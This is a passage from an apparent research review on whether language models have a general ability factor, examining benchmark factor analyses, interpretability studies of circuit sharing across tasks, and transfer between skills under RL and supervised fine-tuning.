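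A further analysis split the models into four periods and used four of the benchmarks. The first component accounted for 79, 92, 80 and 64 percent of the variance in successive periods. The last period began in September 2024, when developers started releasing reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. In that period a second component accounted for about 35 percent, and Krakauer suggests that it separates extended reasoning from recall.

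These percentages come from only 3, 8, 7 and 4 models. Three points always lie in a plane, so three models can yield at most two components, and the first must account for at least half the variance. The benchmarks could also explain the drop to 64 percent. As the best models approach full marks, their scores hardly differ, and chance accounts for more of the remaining difference.

Krakauer treats the evidence for a second dimension as only suggestive, because the dimension never passed a comparison with shuffled scores, and the last period had too few models for the test. But the test had little power to detect a second dimension beside such a large first one. On the five benchmarks, the second eigenvalue needed to exceed 1.48, but the four eigenvalues after the first added up to only about 0.5. Failing the test is therefore not evidence that one dimension is enough.

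When Krakauer also subtracted the first component from the scores, 7 of the 10 correlations between benchmarks became negative, and the average was −0.24. Krakauer takes this as a sign that models give up some skills for others beneath the general factor, but we would expect a negative average even if they didn't. Subtracting a component that weights five tests about equally leaves each model with scores that add up to roughly zero, and this alone pushes the average correlation to about −0.25.

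### Differences between models and mechanisms inside them

All these studies describe differences between models. Each model supplies one row of the table, and a correlation requires more than one row.

If every model had the same copying mechanism and it worked equally well in all of them, it could contribute to every score but not to differences between models' scores, so factor analysis would not detect it. If each model instead had twelve separate mechanisms, one for each of twelve tests, and larger models had better versions of all twelve, the scores would rise together. They would yield a strong general factor even though no mechanism served more than one test.

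Shalizi gives an example from a statistics class in which students analyse ten attributes of different cars. The leading factor correlates with price, engine size, weight, number of passengers and almost everything else, and it measures whether a car is big or small. Big cars have bigger engines and bigger back seats, even though an engine and a back seat don't share a mechanism.

Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that the dominant factor in a large set of benchmark results appeared to be a stand-in for model size, measured by the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Kearns then built a statistical model in which size affects a language model's capabilities and those capabilities affect its scores, with allowance for measurement error. The dominant factor disappeared, and the statistical model predicted scores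 on unfamiliar benchmarks better than an existing method based on size and performance. In Myrvold's terms, size could be a common origin of the scores without being a mechanism inside any one language model.

Other differences in how developers build models could have the same effect. A richer company can buy better training text on every subject, and one that checks its models against popular benchmarks may improve all those scores at once. Removing the trend over time does not remove these influences. Krakauer had parameter counts for only 13 of the 39 models, so much of the remaining 77 percent could reflect size.

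The number of factors can also depend on developers' choices. In Burnell and colleagues' study, models that had undergone *instruction tuning* (fine-tuning on examples of following instructions) did better on the reasoning factor and worse on the text-prediction factor. If developers had tuned all 29 models the same way, these two factors might have been harder to tell apart, even if reasoning and text prediction used separate mechanisms.

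A general factor is still useful for predicting how a new model will do on an old test. With a correlation of 0.73, knowing a model's score on one test reduces the typical error in guessing its score on another by about a third. In Ilić and Gignac's data, where scores had a typical spread of 20 points, the error would fall to about 14. But this works because many other models have already taken both tests. To predict performance on a task that no model has tried, we would have to assume that the task belongs with the others, and we can't claim reach without justifying that assumption.

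The same caution applies to alignment. Suppose that models which flatter users less also tend to review business plans more honestly. This could be because careful developers train for both. In that case, the correlation gives no reason to expect that training a model only to flatter less will also make its reviews more honest. To find out whether it does, a developer has to test the same model's reviews before and after the training.

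### The case for a real general factor

The general factor could reflect a real general ability even if size raises scores. Adding parameters raises test scores only by improving something inside the model, which could be a mechanism that many tasks use. If so, controlling for size would remove part of the ability that researchers were looking for. Kearns's result is therefore compatible with a common mechanism that improves as models grow. In Ilić and Gignac's sample, the number of parameters accounted for only about a quarter of the variance in the general factor. However, their data did not include how much text each model had trained on, so the remaining variance could still reflect scale in a broader sense.

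Defenders can also point to how varied the correlated tasks are. In *AGC-Bench*, Beaty, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) tested 83 models on 67 sets of creative tasks, grouped into brainstorming, problem solving, science, stories, figurative language and humour. One factor accounted for 81.5 percent of the variance across the six groups, and it remained strong after they controlled for performance on a reasoning test with shuffled alphabets. On five tasks that people also took, creativity was more general in the models than in the people.

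This is better evidence than another set of examination questions would be, but the percentage partly results from averaging. If any two of the task sets correlated at only 0.4, the average of ten sets would still correlate with the average of ten others at 0.87, because averaging cancels out what is specific to each set. Model size also remains a rival explanation, since parameter count correlated with overall creativity at 0.69 among the 42 models with published sizes.

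A third defence is that Thomson's model shows only what could be true. Shalizi doesn't offer it as a serious account of thinking. A LessWrong post, also called *g, a statistical myth*, says the argument would be more convincing with a believable theory of thought that had nothing like g in it and still fitted the data. Defenders of g add that psychologists have had every incentive to invent mental tests that don't correlate with the existing ones, and have not managed it. This is a reasonable challenge for human test scores, but a rival explanation is much easier to supply for language models, because developers vary their size, training data and computing power, and these affect many skills at once.

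The defence therefore shows that a common mechanism is possible, but the correlations give little reason to prefer it to many separate mechanisms that improve together. Researchers could get better evidence by training fifty models of the same size on the same text, changing only the random numbers that each starts from. If their scores on different tests still rose and fell together, size, training data and release date could not be the reason, and the case for a common mechanism would be much stronger. If the correlations vanished, it would be more likely that the usual general factor comes from differences in how developers build models. The tests would need many questions, since models this similar might differ so little that chance would hide any pattern.

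To distinguish Spearman's single ability from Thomson's overlapping elements, researchers would have to change parts of one model and measure the effect on every test. Burnell and colleagues proposed something similar in 2023: ablating models and giving each altered version the same tests to get more data. Removing a single general mechanism would lower all the scores, with the largest drops on the tests with the highest loadings. If Thomson is right, removing any one part would slightly lower the scores on some tests and leave the others unchanged, and different parts would affect different sets of tests.

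## Whether different tasks use the same parts of a model for the same job

Researchers find the circuit a model uses for each of several tasks, compare the circuits, and ablate one to see which tasks get worse. The tasks are much simpler than those in the usual benchmarks. An early comparison suggested that a small set of general parts performs much of the computation across tasks. Later experiments have shown that the amount of sharing researchers find depends heavily on how finely they divide the model and how they search it for circuits.

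### How researchers find and compare circuits

The search for the components a model uses in a task starts with two inputs that differ in one respect. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) uses "The keys on the cabinet", which calls for "are", and "The key on the cabinet", which calls for "is". The score is the model's probability for plural verbs minus its probability for singular ones. The researchers then run the model on the first input, but replace one component's activity with its activity from the second. If this *activation patching* makes the score fall sharply, the component matters for getting the verb right.

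Patching each connection between components separately would take one run per connection. *Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients* (EAP-IG) estimates all the effects together. For each connection, it multiplies the change in the sending component's activity between the two sentences by the score's sensitivity to that change. Because the sensitivity may vary, EAP-IG averages it over several points between the two sentences. Researchers then keep the connections with the largest estimated effects as the circuit.

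To check the circuit, they give everything outside it the activity from the wrong sentence and see how much of the model's performance survives. *Faithfulness* is

*F* = (*m*_circuit − *m*_wrong) / (*m*_full − *m*_wrong)

Here *m*_full is the intact model's score, *m*_wrong is its score when it runs entirely on the wrong sentence, and *m*_circuit is its score when only the circuit works normally. If these are 0.9, −0.7 and 0.66, then *F* is 1.36/1.6 = 0.85. Hanna and colleagues used the smallest set of top-ranked connections for which *F* reached 0.85.

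The usual measure of overlap between two circuits is the *Jaccard index*, the number of parts in both divided by the number in at least one. Two circuits of 100 connections with 20 in common have an index of 20/180, or 0.11. The index can be low even when one circuit contains the other, as when a circuit of 100 connections lies inside a circuit of 400 and the index is only 0.25.

A circuit is *necessary* for a task if removing it lowers the model's accuracy on that task. Removing any large set of parts lowers accuracy somewhat, so Li and Subramani compare removing each circuit with removing a random set of the same size and the same mix of heads and blocks. Suppose accuracy is 80 percent in the intact model, 70 percent without the random set and 30 percent without the circuit. The circuit's necessity is then (70 − 30)/80 = 0.5.

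### Two tasks with most of their heads in common

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, compared two tasks in GPT-2 Medium, a small model by today's standards. In the name task, the model reads that Matthew and Robert were at school and that Robert gave a ring to someone, and it has to continue with "Matthew". Its circuit works in three main steps:

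1. Some attention heads detect that "Robert" occurs twice.
2. *Inhibition heads* use this signal to reduce the attention that later heads pay to "Robert".
3. *Mover heads* attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

In the color task, the model reads a list such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and must name the color of the pencil. Many of the same heads detect that "pencil" occurs in both the list and the question, and many of the same mover heads copy the color. The middle step differs, because *content gatherer heads* steer the mover heads toward the right object instead of away from the wrong one. When the researchers blocked attention to the question, accuracy fell from 49.6 percent to 35 percent, about what guessing among three colors would give.

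Merullo and colleagues kept the top 2 percent of heads for each task. Of the 32 heads in at least one circuit, 25 (78 percent) were in both. They inferred that language models may be explainable through a fairly small number of general building blocks. They also pointed out that circuits don't always overlap this much, since one that other researchers had found for comparing years looked entirely different.

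Merullo and colleagues' repair of the color task is better evidence than the percentage, because they used what they had learned from the name task to improve performance on the color task. The inhibition heads were active in the color task too, but they spread their signal over all the colors and slightly lowered performance. When the researchers adjusted four heads so that the color circuit behaved more like the name circuit, accuracy rose from 49.6 to 93.7 percent, and later heads changed as expected from the name circuit.

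Still, both tasks consist of picking one item from a short list and copying it, so we might expect them to share a method. The search also covered only attention heads, not the MLP blocks.

### Parts that every task needs

Li and Subramani widened the comparison to six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, the name task, a multiple-choice task about colors, and an easy and a hard set of science questions. They used five models and two search methods, EAP-IG and *relevance patching* (RelP), which traces the output back through the layers by a different rule. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they took the top 10 percent of components. They defined a task's circuit as the components that were in the top 10 percent for at least half of its examples.

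When the units were attention heads and MLP blocks, the circuits were stable. With EAP-IG, a task's circuit typically covered 88.6 percent of the components found for a single example. But removing a task's own circuit lowered its accuracy, on average, by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing other tasks' circuits. With RelP, the difference was 5.4 points. Removing the circuit for science questions, for example, would have worsened the answers to those questions nearly as much as removing the circuit for some other task.

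Addition was a partial exception. For every other task, removing the components that two circuits shared did the most damage. But the components in the addition circuit that were not in the circuit it was compared with seemed to have a distinct function. Removing them took away 95 percent of accuracy on addition and 25 percent on the other tasks.

In one Llama model, all six circuits shared 17 components: 14 MLP blocks and only three attention heads. One head paid 7.9 times as much attention to the marker at the start of the text as to the rest of the prompt. The other two attended to the words that mattered for each task. Li and Subramani suggest that the shared blocks do general work such as storing knowledge and turning tokens into a useful form. If so, the blocks are closer to general support for any task than to a specific procedure that the six tasks share, but confirming this would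 require finding out what the blocks compute.

The results were reversed for single neurons. With EAP-IG, removing a task's own neurons lowered performance on that task by 29.4 points more than removing other tasks' neurons did. With RelP, the difference was 26.8 points. However, a task's circuit included only about 4 percent of the neurons found for a typical example. The method could identify neurons that mattered for adding one pair of numbers, but most of them did not recur across examples often enough to be included in the addition circuit.

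Li and Subramani also tried *sparse autoencoder features*, which are patterns of activity that a second network extracts from the model in the hope that each will have a single meaning. In the one model they tested, the features behaved much like neurons. None of the three kinds of unit produced circuits that were both stable within a task and specific to that task.

### Why the count depends on the grain and the method

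Some of the overlap between components follows from arithmetic. Gemma 2 2B, one of the five models, has 208 attention heads and 26 MLP blocks, so the top 10 percent is 23 components. The Gemma circuits found with EAP-IG consist almost entirely of MLP blocks. Any two sets of 23 blocks chosen from 26 must share at least 20, which gives a Jaccard index of at least 20/26, or 0.77. A method that favors MLP blocks this heavily will therefore produce high overlap whatever the tasks are.

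The same 26 blocks contain more than 200,000 neurons, and most pairs of tasks barely overlapped in the neurons they used. Whether a model has "few shared mechanisms" therefore depends partly on whether we count blocks or neurons.

The choice of method affected the circuits even more than the choice of task. When the units were components, EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56 on average, while the circuits that EAP-IG and RelP found for the *same* task overlapped by only 0.23. This suggests that the circuits reflect the method used to find them as well as how the model does the task.

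These results support the earlier concern that researchers can easily find overlapping components whether or not the tasks share a method. The percentage of shared components is therefore a poor way to tell whether tasks share a method, though some may do so.

### Different circuits for the same work

Low overlap between circuits can also mislead. Hanna and colleagues studied whether language models separate the form of language from its uses, as some neuroscientists think the brain does. Their five formal tasks included matching verbs to subjects and forming the plural of an invented word such as "trult". Their five functional tasks included recalling capital cities and tracking which object is in which box. The researchers found a circuit for each task in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters.

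The median overlap between circuits was 0.11, and for pairs of formal tasks it was only slightly higher, at 0.15. The circuits for naming a country's capital and naming a capital's country had an overlap of 0.43, but these are almost the same task. The circuits for simple arithmetic and for deciding which of two years is later did not overlap especially strongly, although both tasks involve numbers.

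Every circuit contained every MLP block. Removing the connections common to all the circuits shrank each circuit by at least half, but lowered the median overlap only from 0.11 to 0.10. So these common connections explain some of the sharing between tasks, and a little remains without them.

Whether 0.11 is low depends on the size of the circuits. Most contained between 1 and 3 percent of the model's connections. Two random circuits with 2 percent each would have an expected index of about 0.01, so 0.11 is roughly ten times the chance level. When Hanna and colleagues built circuits from whole components instead of connections, the average circuit contained about 25 percent of the model. Two random circuits of that size would have an expected index of about 0.14, so 0.11 would not be evidence of sharing.

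They also ran each task's circuit on the other tasks and measured its faithfulness, or how much of the model's performance it recovered. A circuit typically recovered 11 percent when both tasks were formal and 14 percent when both were functional. When the circuit came from one group and the task from the other, the medians were 1 and 5 percent. These small differences separate the two groups of tasks, which the overlap between circuits did not. The separation was clearer when the circuits consisted of whole components or neurons.

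The measures can disagree because overlap counts every connection equally. Suppose two circuits have only 10 of 190 connections in common, an overlap of 0.05. If those 10 carry most of the information both tasks need, each circuit may still perform fairly well on the other's task. Running a circuit on a second task is more informative because it takes the importance of connections into account. But this measure is also imperfect, because large circuits tend to do better on everything, and a circuit can do well partly because it happens to leave out parts that hurt performance on the second task.

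Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, found a more extreme mismatch within a single task. Their models had to copy a word from an earlier sequence, so that after seeing A B C D and some unrelated words, a model given A B C should produce D. They varied only how common the words were, using four frequency ranges and one mixed set. They searched for a circuit three times with each set in each of five small models, which gave 75 circuits.

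In the largest model, only 21 to 27 percent of the connections matched across repeated searches with equally common words, but each circuit worked about as well on the data from the other searches as on its own data. Even connections that turned up for only one frequency range, and so looked specialized for, say, rare words, raised accuracy on the other ranges 97 percent as much as on the range where they were found. In every model except the smallest, the connections found in at least three of the five conditions recovered about 99 percent of the full circuit's accuracy.

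Bayat Makou and colleagues call this *phantom specialization*. A model often has several routes that can carry the same information, and their search method removed connections one by one as long as the output barely changed. When either of two routes can be removed with little effect, the search keeps whichever one it tests last. A second search may keep the other route, even though the model works the same way in both cases.

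The connections that most searches found contained a disproportionate number of the copying heads described earlier. The copying mechanism was the same for rare and common words, even though the full lists of connections looked different.

### Counting down to the end

The best example of different tasks using one mechanism for the same job comes from Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026), in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*. They asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to write sentences of a given length that ended in a given word, such as a ten-word sentence ending in "telescope". For targets of up to ten words, the model almost always got the length exactly right, so it must keep track of how many words are left.

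To find where it did so, they took pairs of prompts that differed only in the target length, such as six words and ten. They ran the model on the ten-word prompt and stopped just before the sixth word. They then replaced the activity at the token "-word", which follows the number in the prompt, with the activity from the six-word prompt. The model now strongly favored ending the sentence with "telescope". The swap worked from about layer 4 through layer 18, then abruptly stopped working, which suggests that later parts of the sentence receive the length from this token by layer 18.

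Only three attention heads in layer 18 moved a noticeable amount of information from that token. One was most active fairly early in the sentence, another became active around the middle, and the third peaked at the end. Their combined output rose smoothly as the sentence approached its target, whatever the target was.

An attention head compares a *query*, computed at the current position, with a *key* at each earlier position, and takes more information from the positions whose keys match better. In the countdown heads, the key represents the target length and the query represents how far the text has got. Dunefsky and colleagues found that the keys for different lengths lie along a curve, and that the queries for different positions lie along a similar curve. The two curves line up so that the match is usually best when the position equals the target.

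A simplified version places the numbers 6 degrees apart on a circle, so a target of 10 is at 60 degrees. The match between the query and the target is the cosine of the angle between them. At the second word, the query is at 12 degrees and the match is cos 48° = 0.67. The match rises to cos 18° = 0.95 at the seventh word and 1 at the tenth, without any part of the model having to subtract one number from another. Several heads that respond at different distances can together measure the remaining distance more precisely than one head could.

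The next experiment had no explicit target. The model read two random strings of equal length, followed by a third, and predicted that the third would end at about the same point as the others. Dunefsky and colleagues then replaced the activity at the closing marks of the first two strings, which were 30, 40 or 50 characters long, with activity from a prompt whose strings had between 10 and 24 characters. After this change, the model usually predicted that the third string would end near the shorter length.

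Keys for strings, DNA sequences and sentences also resembled one another systematically. As length increased in one format, the length with the best-matching key in another increased almost linearly, as if each word counted for a fixed number of characters. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) found curves of the same shape in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which uses them to decide where to break lines in fixed-width text, so two companies' models had apparently arrived at the same solution.

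To look for other uses, Dunefsky and colleagues recorded the typical output of layer 18's attention heads one or two words before the end of a sentence. They then searched a large collection of texts and conversations for places where the heads produced similar output. They found it near the ends of tweets quoted in news articles, cells in text tables, rounded numbers, and cryptographic hashes, as well as throughout a haiku.

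This part of the evidence is weaker because the researchers selected the examples they found interesting and did not remove the heads to see whether the model lost track of these lengths. The heads could be active near the end of a tweet without much affecting what the model predicts there. The evidence for a shared mechanism is therefore good for sentences and strings, but only suggestive for the rest.

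Another good candidate for a mechanism that different tasks share is the one Llama 3.1 8B uses for addition. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* describes a general-purpose addition module that works on circular representations of numbers. According to Dunefsky and colleagues, the model uses the same kind of addition for plain numbers, months, weekdays and hours. For example, it can use its routine for sums to work out that six months after August is February.

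Both mechanisms should work on formats that nobody has tested, but an adding routine doesn't help if the model fails to recognize a problem as addition.

### One head, different contents

"The same job" can be ambiguous. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, translated the output of individual attention heads into the words it most resembled. For some heads, these words described the task. For example, when a prompt asked for the opposite of "push", one head's output most resembled "opposite" and "reverse".

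They compared prompts that state a task in words with prompts that only give examples, such as "Korea: Seoul; Japan:". On average, the two styles shared 73 percent of the task-describing heads. The criterion was lenient, since a head counted if just one of its top ten words fit the task in a tenth of the prompts. Firmer support comes from a further experiment, in which the researchers copied the heads' average activity from either kind of prompt into a prompt containing only "Japan:". Both sources raised the number of correct answers by similar amounts, while activity from a related task, such as naming Japan's currency, did not have the same effect.

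For a single task, then, these heads do the same job however the user phrases the request. It is less clear whether they do the same job across tasks. One head's output meant "cities" when the model had to name a capital and "companies" when it had to name a product's maker. We could say that the head has one job, signaling what kind of answer to look for, or that it has a different job in each task.

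The choice matters to someone who wants to change the model. Disabling the head would probably affect both tasks, while removing only the "cities" pattern from its output should affect questions about capitals but not questions about companies.

Mohapatra and Bassett (2026), in *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, studied how components' roles change with the task when the information in the prompt stays the same. Each prompt stated whether there was a link from A to B, from B to C, and from A to C. One instruction asked whether A led to C by way of B, and another asked whether there was a direct link from A to C. In one small model, switching from the first instruction to the second more than doubled an early attention head's influence on a later one, and changed its influence on another head from negative to slightly positive.

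In two larger models, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 14B, the researchers altered an early internal state so that the model answered about the second link while the written instruction still asked about the first. The same later heads then responded to the second link. The researchers also built a formula that predicts how a later head will react to a change in an earlier one, and fitted it separately with and without the alteration. The formula for the current condition had 53.6 percent less error than the average of the two in Gemma, but only 5.0 percent less in Qwen. How much a role changes with the task evidently varies a good deal between models.

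The same attention head can pass on different information in two tasks, with different effects on the later parts of the model. A developer who sees what strengthening a head does in one task therefore can't assume it will do the same in another.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Weight Patching* that a head can also seem important to an ability when it only collects or amplifies signals from earlier parts of the model. To look for the ability's source, they copy the weights of one component at a time from a model trained to follow instructions into the original model. If this restores part of the internal state associated with following instructions, the component's own weights probably contribute to the ability. They found likely sources in early layers, while heads in the middle layers mainly gathered and passed on the signal.

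### A shared core behind unwanted copying

Most of this research concerns abilities, but one recent experiment tried to remove a fault. A model that reads "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is" is more likely to continue with "Tokyo" than it would be without the first sentence. Earlier researchers had found heads whose removal reduces this copying, and thought that different kinds of question mostly involved different heads.

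In *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, Zheng and Shi (2026) repeated the search for each of 19 kinds of relation, such as a country and its capital or a thing and one of its parts. They chose 80 heads in Llama 3.1 8B for each relation. Their score was the improvement from removing the heads divided by the harm the distracting sentence had done, so a score of 1 means that removal exactly undid the harm.

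A set of heads worked best on the relation it was chosen for, less well on related ones, and worst on unrelated ones. But 80 heads chosen from a mixture of all the relations scored 1.46 on average, slightly better than the 1.40 for heads chosen for the particular relation. Many of the same heads also turned up repeatedly across searches. The heads that rarely turned up scored only 0.08, so most of the apparent specialization had little effect.

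Zheng and Shi conclude that a shared core is responsible for much of the copying, with some variation for particular relations. But when they excluded the 80 shared heads and removed the next best ones for each family of relations instead, the score was still 0.96, meaning that nearly all the harm was undone. This suggests that the behavior depends on many heads that can each be pushed in the right direction. Scores above 1 also indicate that removal does more than cancel the distraction.

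In the main model, heads chosen from mixed examples reduced the copying and did less damage to ordinary answers than the single-relation heads that Zheng and Shi tested. Developers may therefore find corrections that hold more widely if they use varied examples instead of a single kind, at least for a fault this simple.

### Tests for a shared mechanism

A claim that several tasks share a mechanism should first pass a test of *specificity*. Removing the mechanism should damage the tasks that are said to use it more than it damages unrelated tasks, and more than removing random parts of the same size and type would. The component-level circuits of Li and Subramani mostly fail this test. An experimenter could apply it to the countdown heads by removing them and checking whether the model writes sentences and table cells of the wrong length but still names capital cities correctly. Finding no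 damage would not rule out a shared mechanism, because other heads sometimes compensate for the missing ones.

*Interchange* between tasks is a more demanding test. If two tasks use a mechanism for the same job, copying the mechanism's activity from one task into the other should change the answer in a predictable way. A part that merely keeps the model running would fail this test, since its activity contains no information about either answer.

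Dunefsky and colleagues transferred lengths from one sentence prompt to another and from one string prompt to another, but they inferred the link between the two formats from the similarity of their keys. A direct test would insert the key from a string prompt into a sentence prompt. If five characters corresponded to one word, the key from a 50-character string should make the model end its sentence after ten words. Any other definite length would count against the claimed link.

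The test that is hardest to pass by luck is *prediction of a new task*, in which researchers should say in advance whether a task uses the mechanism and how altering the mechanism will change the result. Merullo and colleagues did something like this when they used what they had learned from the name task to fix the model's errors on the color task. So did Dunefsky and colleagues, whose search for similar activity turned up DNA sequences and led them to the experiment with random strings. As the earlier calculation showed, one such success can make a shared mechanism much more probable.

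Researchers should also predict where a mechanism will have no effect. A correction that works through a particular mechanism should not affect tasks that don't use it. Researchers who claim that misaligned models share certain attention heads should likewise predict which tasks don't depend on those heads. To support a conclusion about general intelligence, they would also need the random sample of tasks mentioned earlier and a measure of how much the known mechanisms contribute to performance on each task. Counting down, adding and copying are useful in many tasks, but nobody has shown that a short list of such routines accounts for most of what a large model can do.

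## Whether training on one skill improves others

If two skills share a mechanism and training on one improves that mechanism, the other skill should improve too. Researchers call this *transfer*. Measuring transfer tests reach more directly than looking for overlap between circuits, because it shows how a model performs on tasks left out of the training.

Two skills may share a mechanism even if training on one doesn't improve the other. The training may have improved other parts of the model instead of the shared mechanism, or the mechanism may contribute so little to the second skill that improving it barely changes performance.

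Scores can also rise together for reasons that have little to do with a shared skill. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 science questions but gives only half of them in the format the grading program accepts, so it scores 30. If practice on logic puzzles teaches it to use that format every time, its science score doubles to 60 although it knows no more science. The model may also have seen the test questions in its original training text, so that later practice only helps it recall the answers.

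A model trained on one skill sometimes gains a second from a teacher model. In *on-policy distillation*, a student model writes its own answers and a teacher model guides its corrections. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) found that students trained this way on only code or science questions generally got better at mathematics. Changing the teacher made more difference than changing the subject of the questions, which suggests that much of the improvement probably came from the teacher's abilities.

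### Imitating solutions and earning rewards

Most of these experiments use one of two training methods. *Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) trains a model to imitate worked solutions. In *reinforcement learning* (RL), the model attempts each problem several times, and training makes the attempts that reached the right answer more likely.

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li et al., 2025) compared more than 20 open models that did well in mathematics and found that most had not transferred their gains to other subjects. Models tuned with reinforcement learning (RL) transferred more of their gains than models tuned with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Because the models also differed in many other ways, Huan and colleagues then trained copies of one model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on the same math problems. They trained some copies with SFT to imitate solutions by a larger model,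 Qwen3-32B, and another with RL, using only the correct answers.

The average score on four math tests rose from 27.7 percent to 49.8 with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on long reasoning and to 53.8 with reinforcement learning (RL). The two methods differed far more on programming and instruction following. On a programming test, SFT lowered the score from 29.7 percent to 21.9, while RL raised it to 40.6. On a test of following instructions, SFT lowered the score from 69.2 percent to 42.3, while RL left it at 70.0. Scores on graduate-level science rose from 42.6 percent to 55.9 with SFT and to 57.7 with RL.

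One planning test has a large effect on the overall results. The base model scored only 10.7 percent on it, and every trained copy scored at least 65 percent. Without it, the average gain on the other three reasoning tests is 9.5 points for RL and 0.9 for SFT. The test also distorts the *transferability index* that Huan and colleagues use, which divides the average relative gain on other tests by the average relative gain in mathematics. The copy that imitated short answers learned the least mathematics, but its index for other reasoning tests was 741, compared with about 80 for the RL copy.

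Some of the losses may also be due to answer format. On HaluEval, a model has to judge, yes or no, whether a text contains invented facts, so guessing should score about 50 percent. After SFT on long reasoning, the model scored 2.3, which suggests that it mostly failed to answer in the expected form.

Huan and colleagues attribute the advantage of RL to smaller changes inside the model, but that can't be the only reason. On mathematics, their measure of internal change was 8.5 for RL and 19.2 for SFT on long reasoning, which supports their explanation. But on the tests that required little reasoning, the figures were almost the same (36.9 and 38.2), even though the RL copy averaged 53.2 percent and the SFT copy 21.1 percent.

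In a follow-up, *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT on the same collection of math problems. RL improved both models at mathematics, but on many other tasks it raised one model's score and lowered the other's. SFT made Gemma worse at everything outside mathematics. It also lowered Qwen's scores on many tasks, but Qwen did better on the graduate science test after SFT than after RL.

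Cheng and colleagues think Qwen suffered less because the solutions it imitated came from another Qwen model. The learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights, was 50 times as high in their SFT as in their RL, so some of the forgetting may come from that setting rather than from imitation itself.

### Choosing a strategy and carrying it out

Cheng and colleagues compared how Qwen approached 240 questions before and after RL, with 16 attempts at each question. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. On one programming problem, the original model used three strategies and the trained model used only one of them. About 13 percent of the trained model's responses followed a strategy that the original model had not used on the same question, though the original model might have used it if given more attempts.

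Cheng and colleagues propose that a model first chooses a strategy and then carries it out, and that RL can improve scores by changing the choice. In their mathematical version of this idea, RL keeps only the strategies that similar training problems supported most, and leaves the proportions among them as they were. Let *S* be the set of strategies that survive, *M* the set that works on a new task, and P₀ a probability before training. After training, the probability of choosing a strategy that works is

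P₀(*S* and *M*) / P₀(*S*)

For example, suppose that on a new task the model uses exhaustive search 50 percent of the time, algebra 30 percent and working backward 20 percent, and that math training keeps only algebra and working backward. If the task requires algebra, the chance of choosing it rises from 0.3 to 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. If the task requires exhaustive search, the chance of choosing it falls from 0.5 to 0. Training therefore makes the model more likely to solve the first task and unable to solve the second, without changing how well it carries out any strategy.

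The derivation is simplified because it assumes that the list of strategies is fixed and that training problems do not interfere with one another. It does fit Huan and colleagues' observation that RL mainly changed the probabilities of connecting words such as "but" and "so", which often mark a turn in the reasoning. If the account is right, mathematics and programming may share a mechanism for deciding how to approach a problem. That would be a real shared mechanism, but it could transfer bad choices as easily as good ones.

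RL can also raise a model's first-attempt score while reducing the range of problems it can solve. Suppose a model solves half the problems in a set with probability 0.3 per attempt and the other half with probability 0.005. It solves about 15 percent at the first attempt, but nearly all of them within 1,024 attempts. If training raises the 0.3 to 0.8 and lowers the 0.005 to 0, the model solves 40 percent at the first attempt but never more than half. This was the pattern Cheng and colleagues found most often, especially in mathematics. But on BoxNet, a planning task the original Qwen model rarely solved, RL on mathematics raised both the share solved at the first attempt, from 3.8 to 9.9 percent, and the share solved within 1,024 attempts, from 34 to 51 percent.

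### Mathematics gains from everything, logic from little

In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used RL to train a smaller model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on one of four subjects at a time. The logic problems are about islanders who always lie or always tell the truth, and the puzzles cover 36 other types. The table shows the gains in percentage points.

| Trained on | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Puzzles |
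|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 25.7 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 3.8 |
| Science | 20.8 | 27.3 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Logic | 24.2 | 13.4 | 76.6 | 3.4 |
| Puzzles | 18.2 | 18.5 | 12.8 | 26.7 |

Practice on logic improved mathematics almost as much as practice on mathematics did, but practice on mathematics added only 9 points to logic, compared with 77 from practice on logic itself. If the first result were because both rely on one reasoning mechanism that practice strengthens, practice on mathematics should also have helped a good deal with logic. Yang and colleagues suggest instead that pretraining, the model's original training on large amounts of text, included a lot of mathematics, and that almost any RL brings out what the model learned from it. Pretraining probably included few logic problems of this kind.

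The gains in science are less impressive than they look because the scores stayed below chance. Random guessing would score 25 percent on this test's four-option questions. The model began at between 8 and 11 percent and reached only 20 and 22 percent after training on mathematics or logic. Much of the improvement may have come from giving a usable answer more often.

The order of training also mattered. A model trained only on science scored 38.3 percent on the science test. A model trained on mathematics and then science scored 40.8 percent, but one trained on science and then mathematics scored 25.4 percent. If training only improved a shared mechanism, adding mathematics after science would not have lowered the science score. The mathematics training probably changed something the model needed for science, which later training on science could repair.

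*Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning* (2026) tested transfer between mathematics and code in models of several sizes, including some without pretraining. Models without pretraining could still learn to write coherent solutions in the subject they trained on. But no model trained on one subject generalized to the other.

Where transfer occurs, it is good evidence of greater breadth, since researchers tested the model on each subject. It is weaker evidence of reach, because the largest gains from other subjects were in mathematics, probably the subject the model had already seen most, and the smallest were on the puzzles, which were probably among the least familiar tasks.

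### One circuit for short and long sums

A model can also generalize poorly within a single skill, for example by adding short numbers well and long ones badly. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) proposes that a model generalizes better if it uses one circuit consistently across a task's inputs. A model that learns a separate method for each length of number will have no method for the lengths it hasn't learned.

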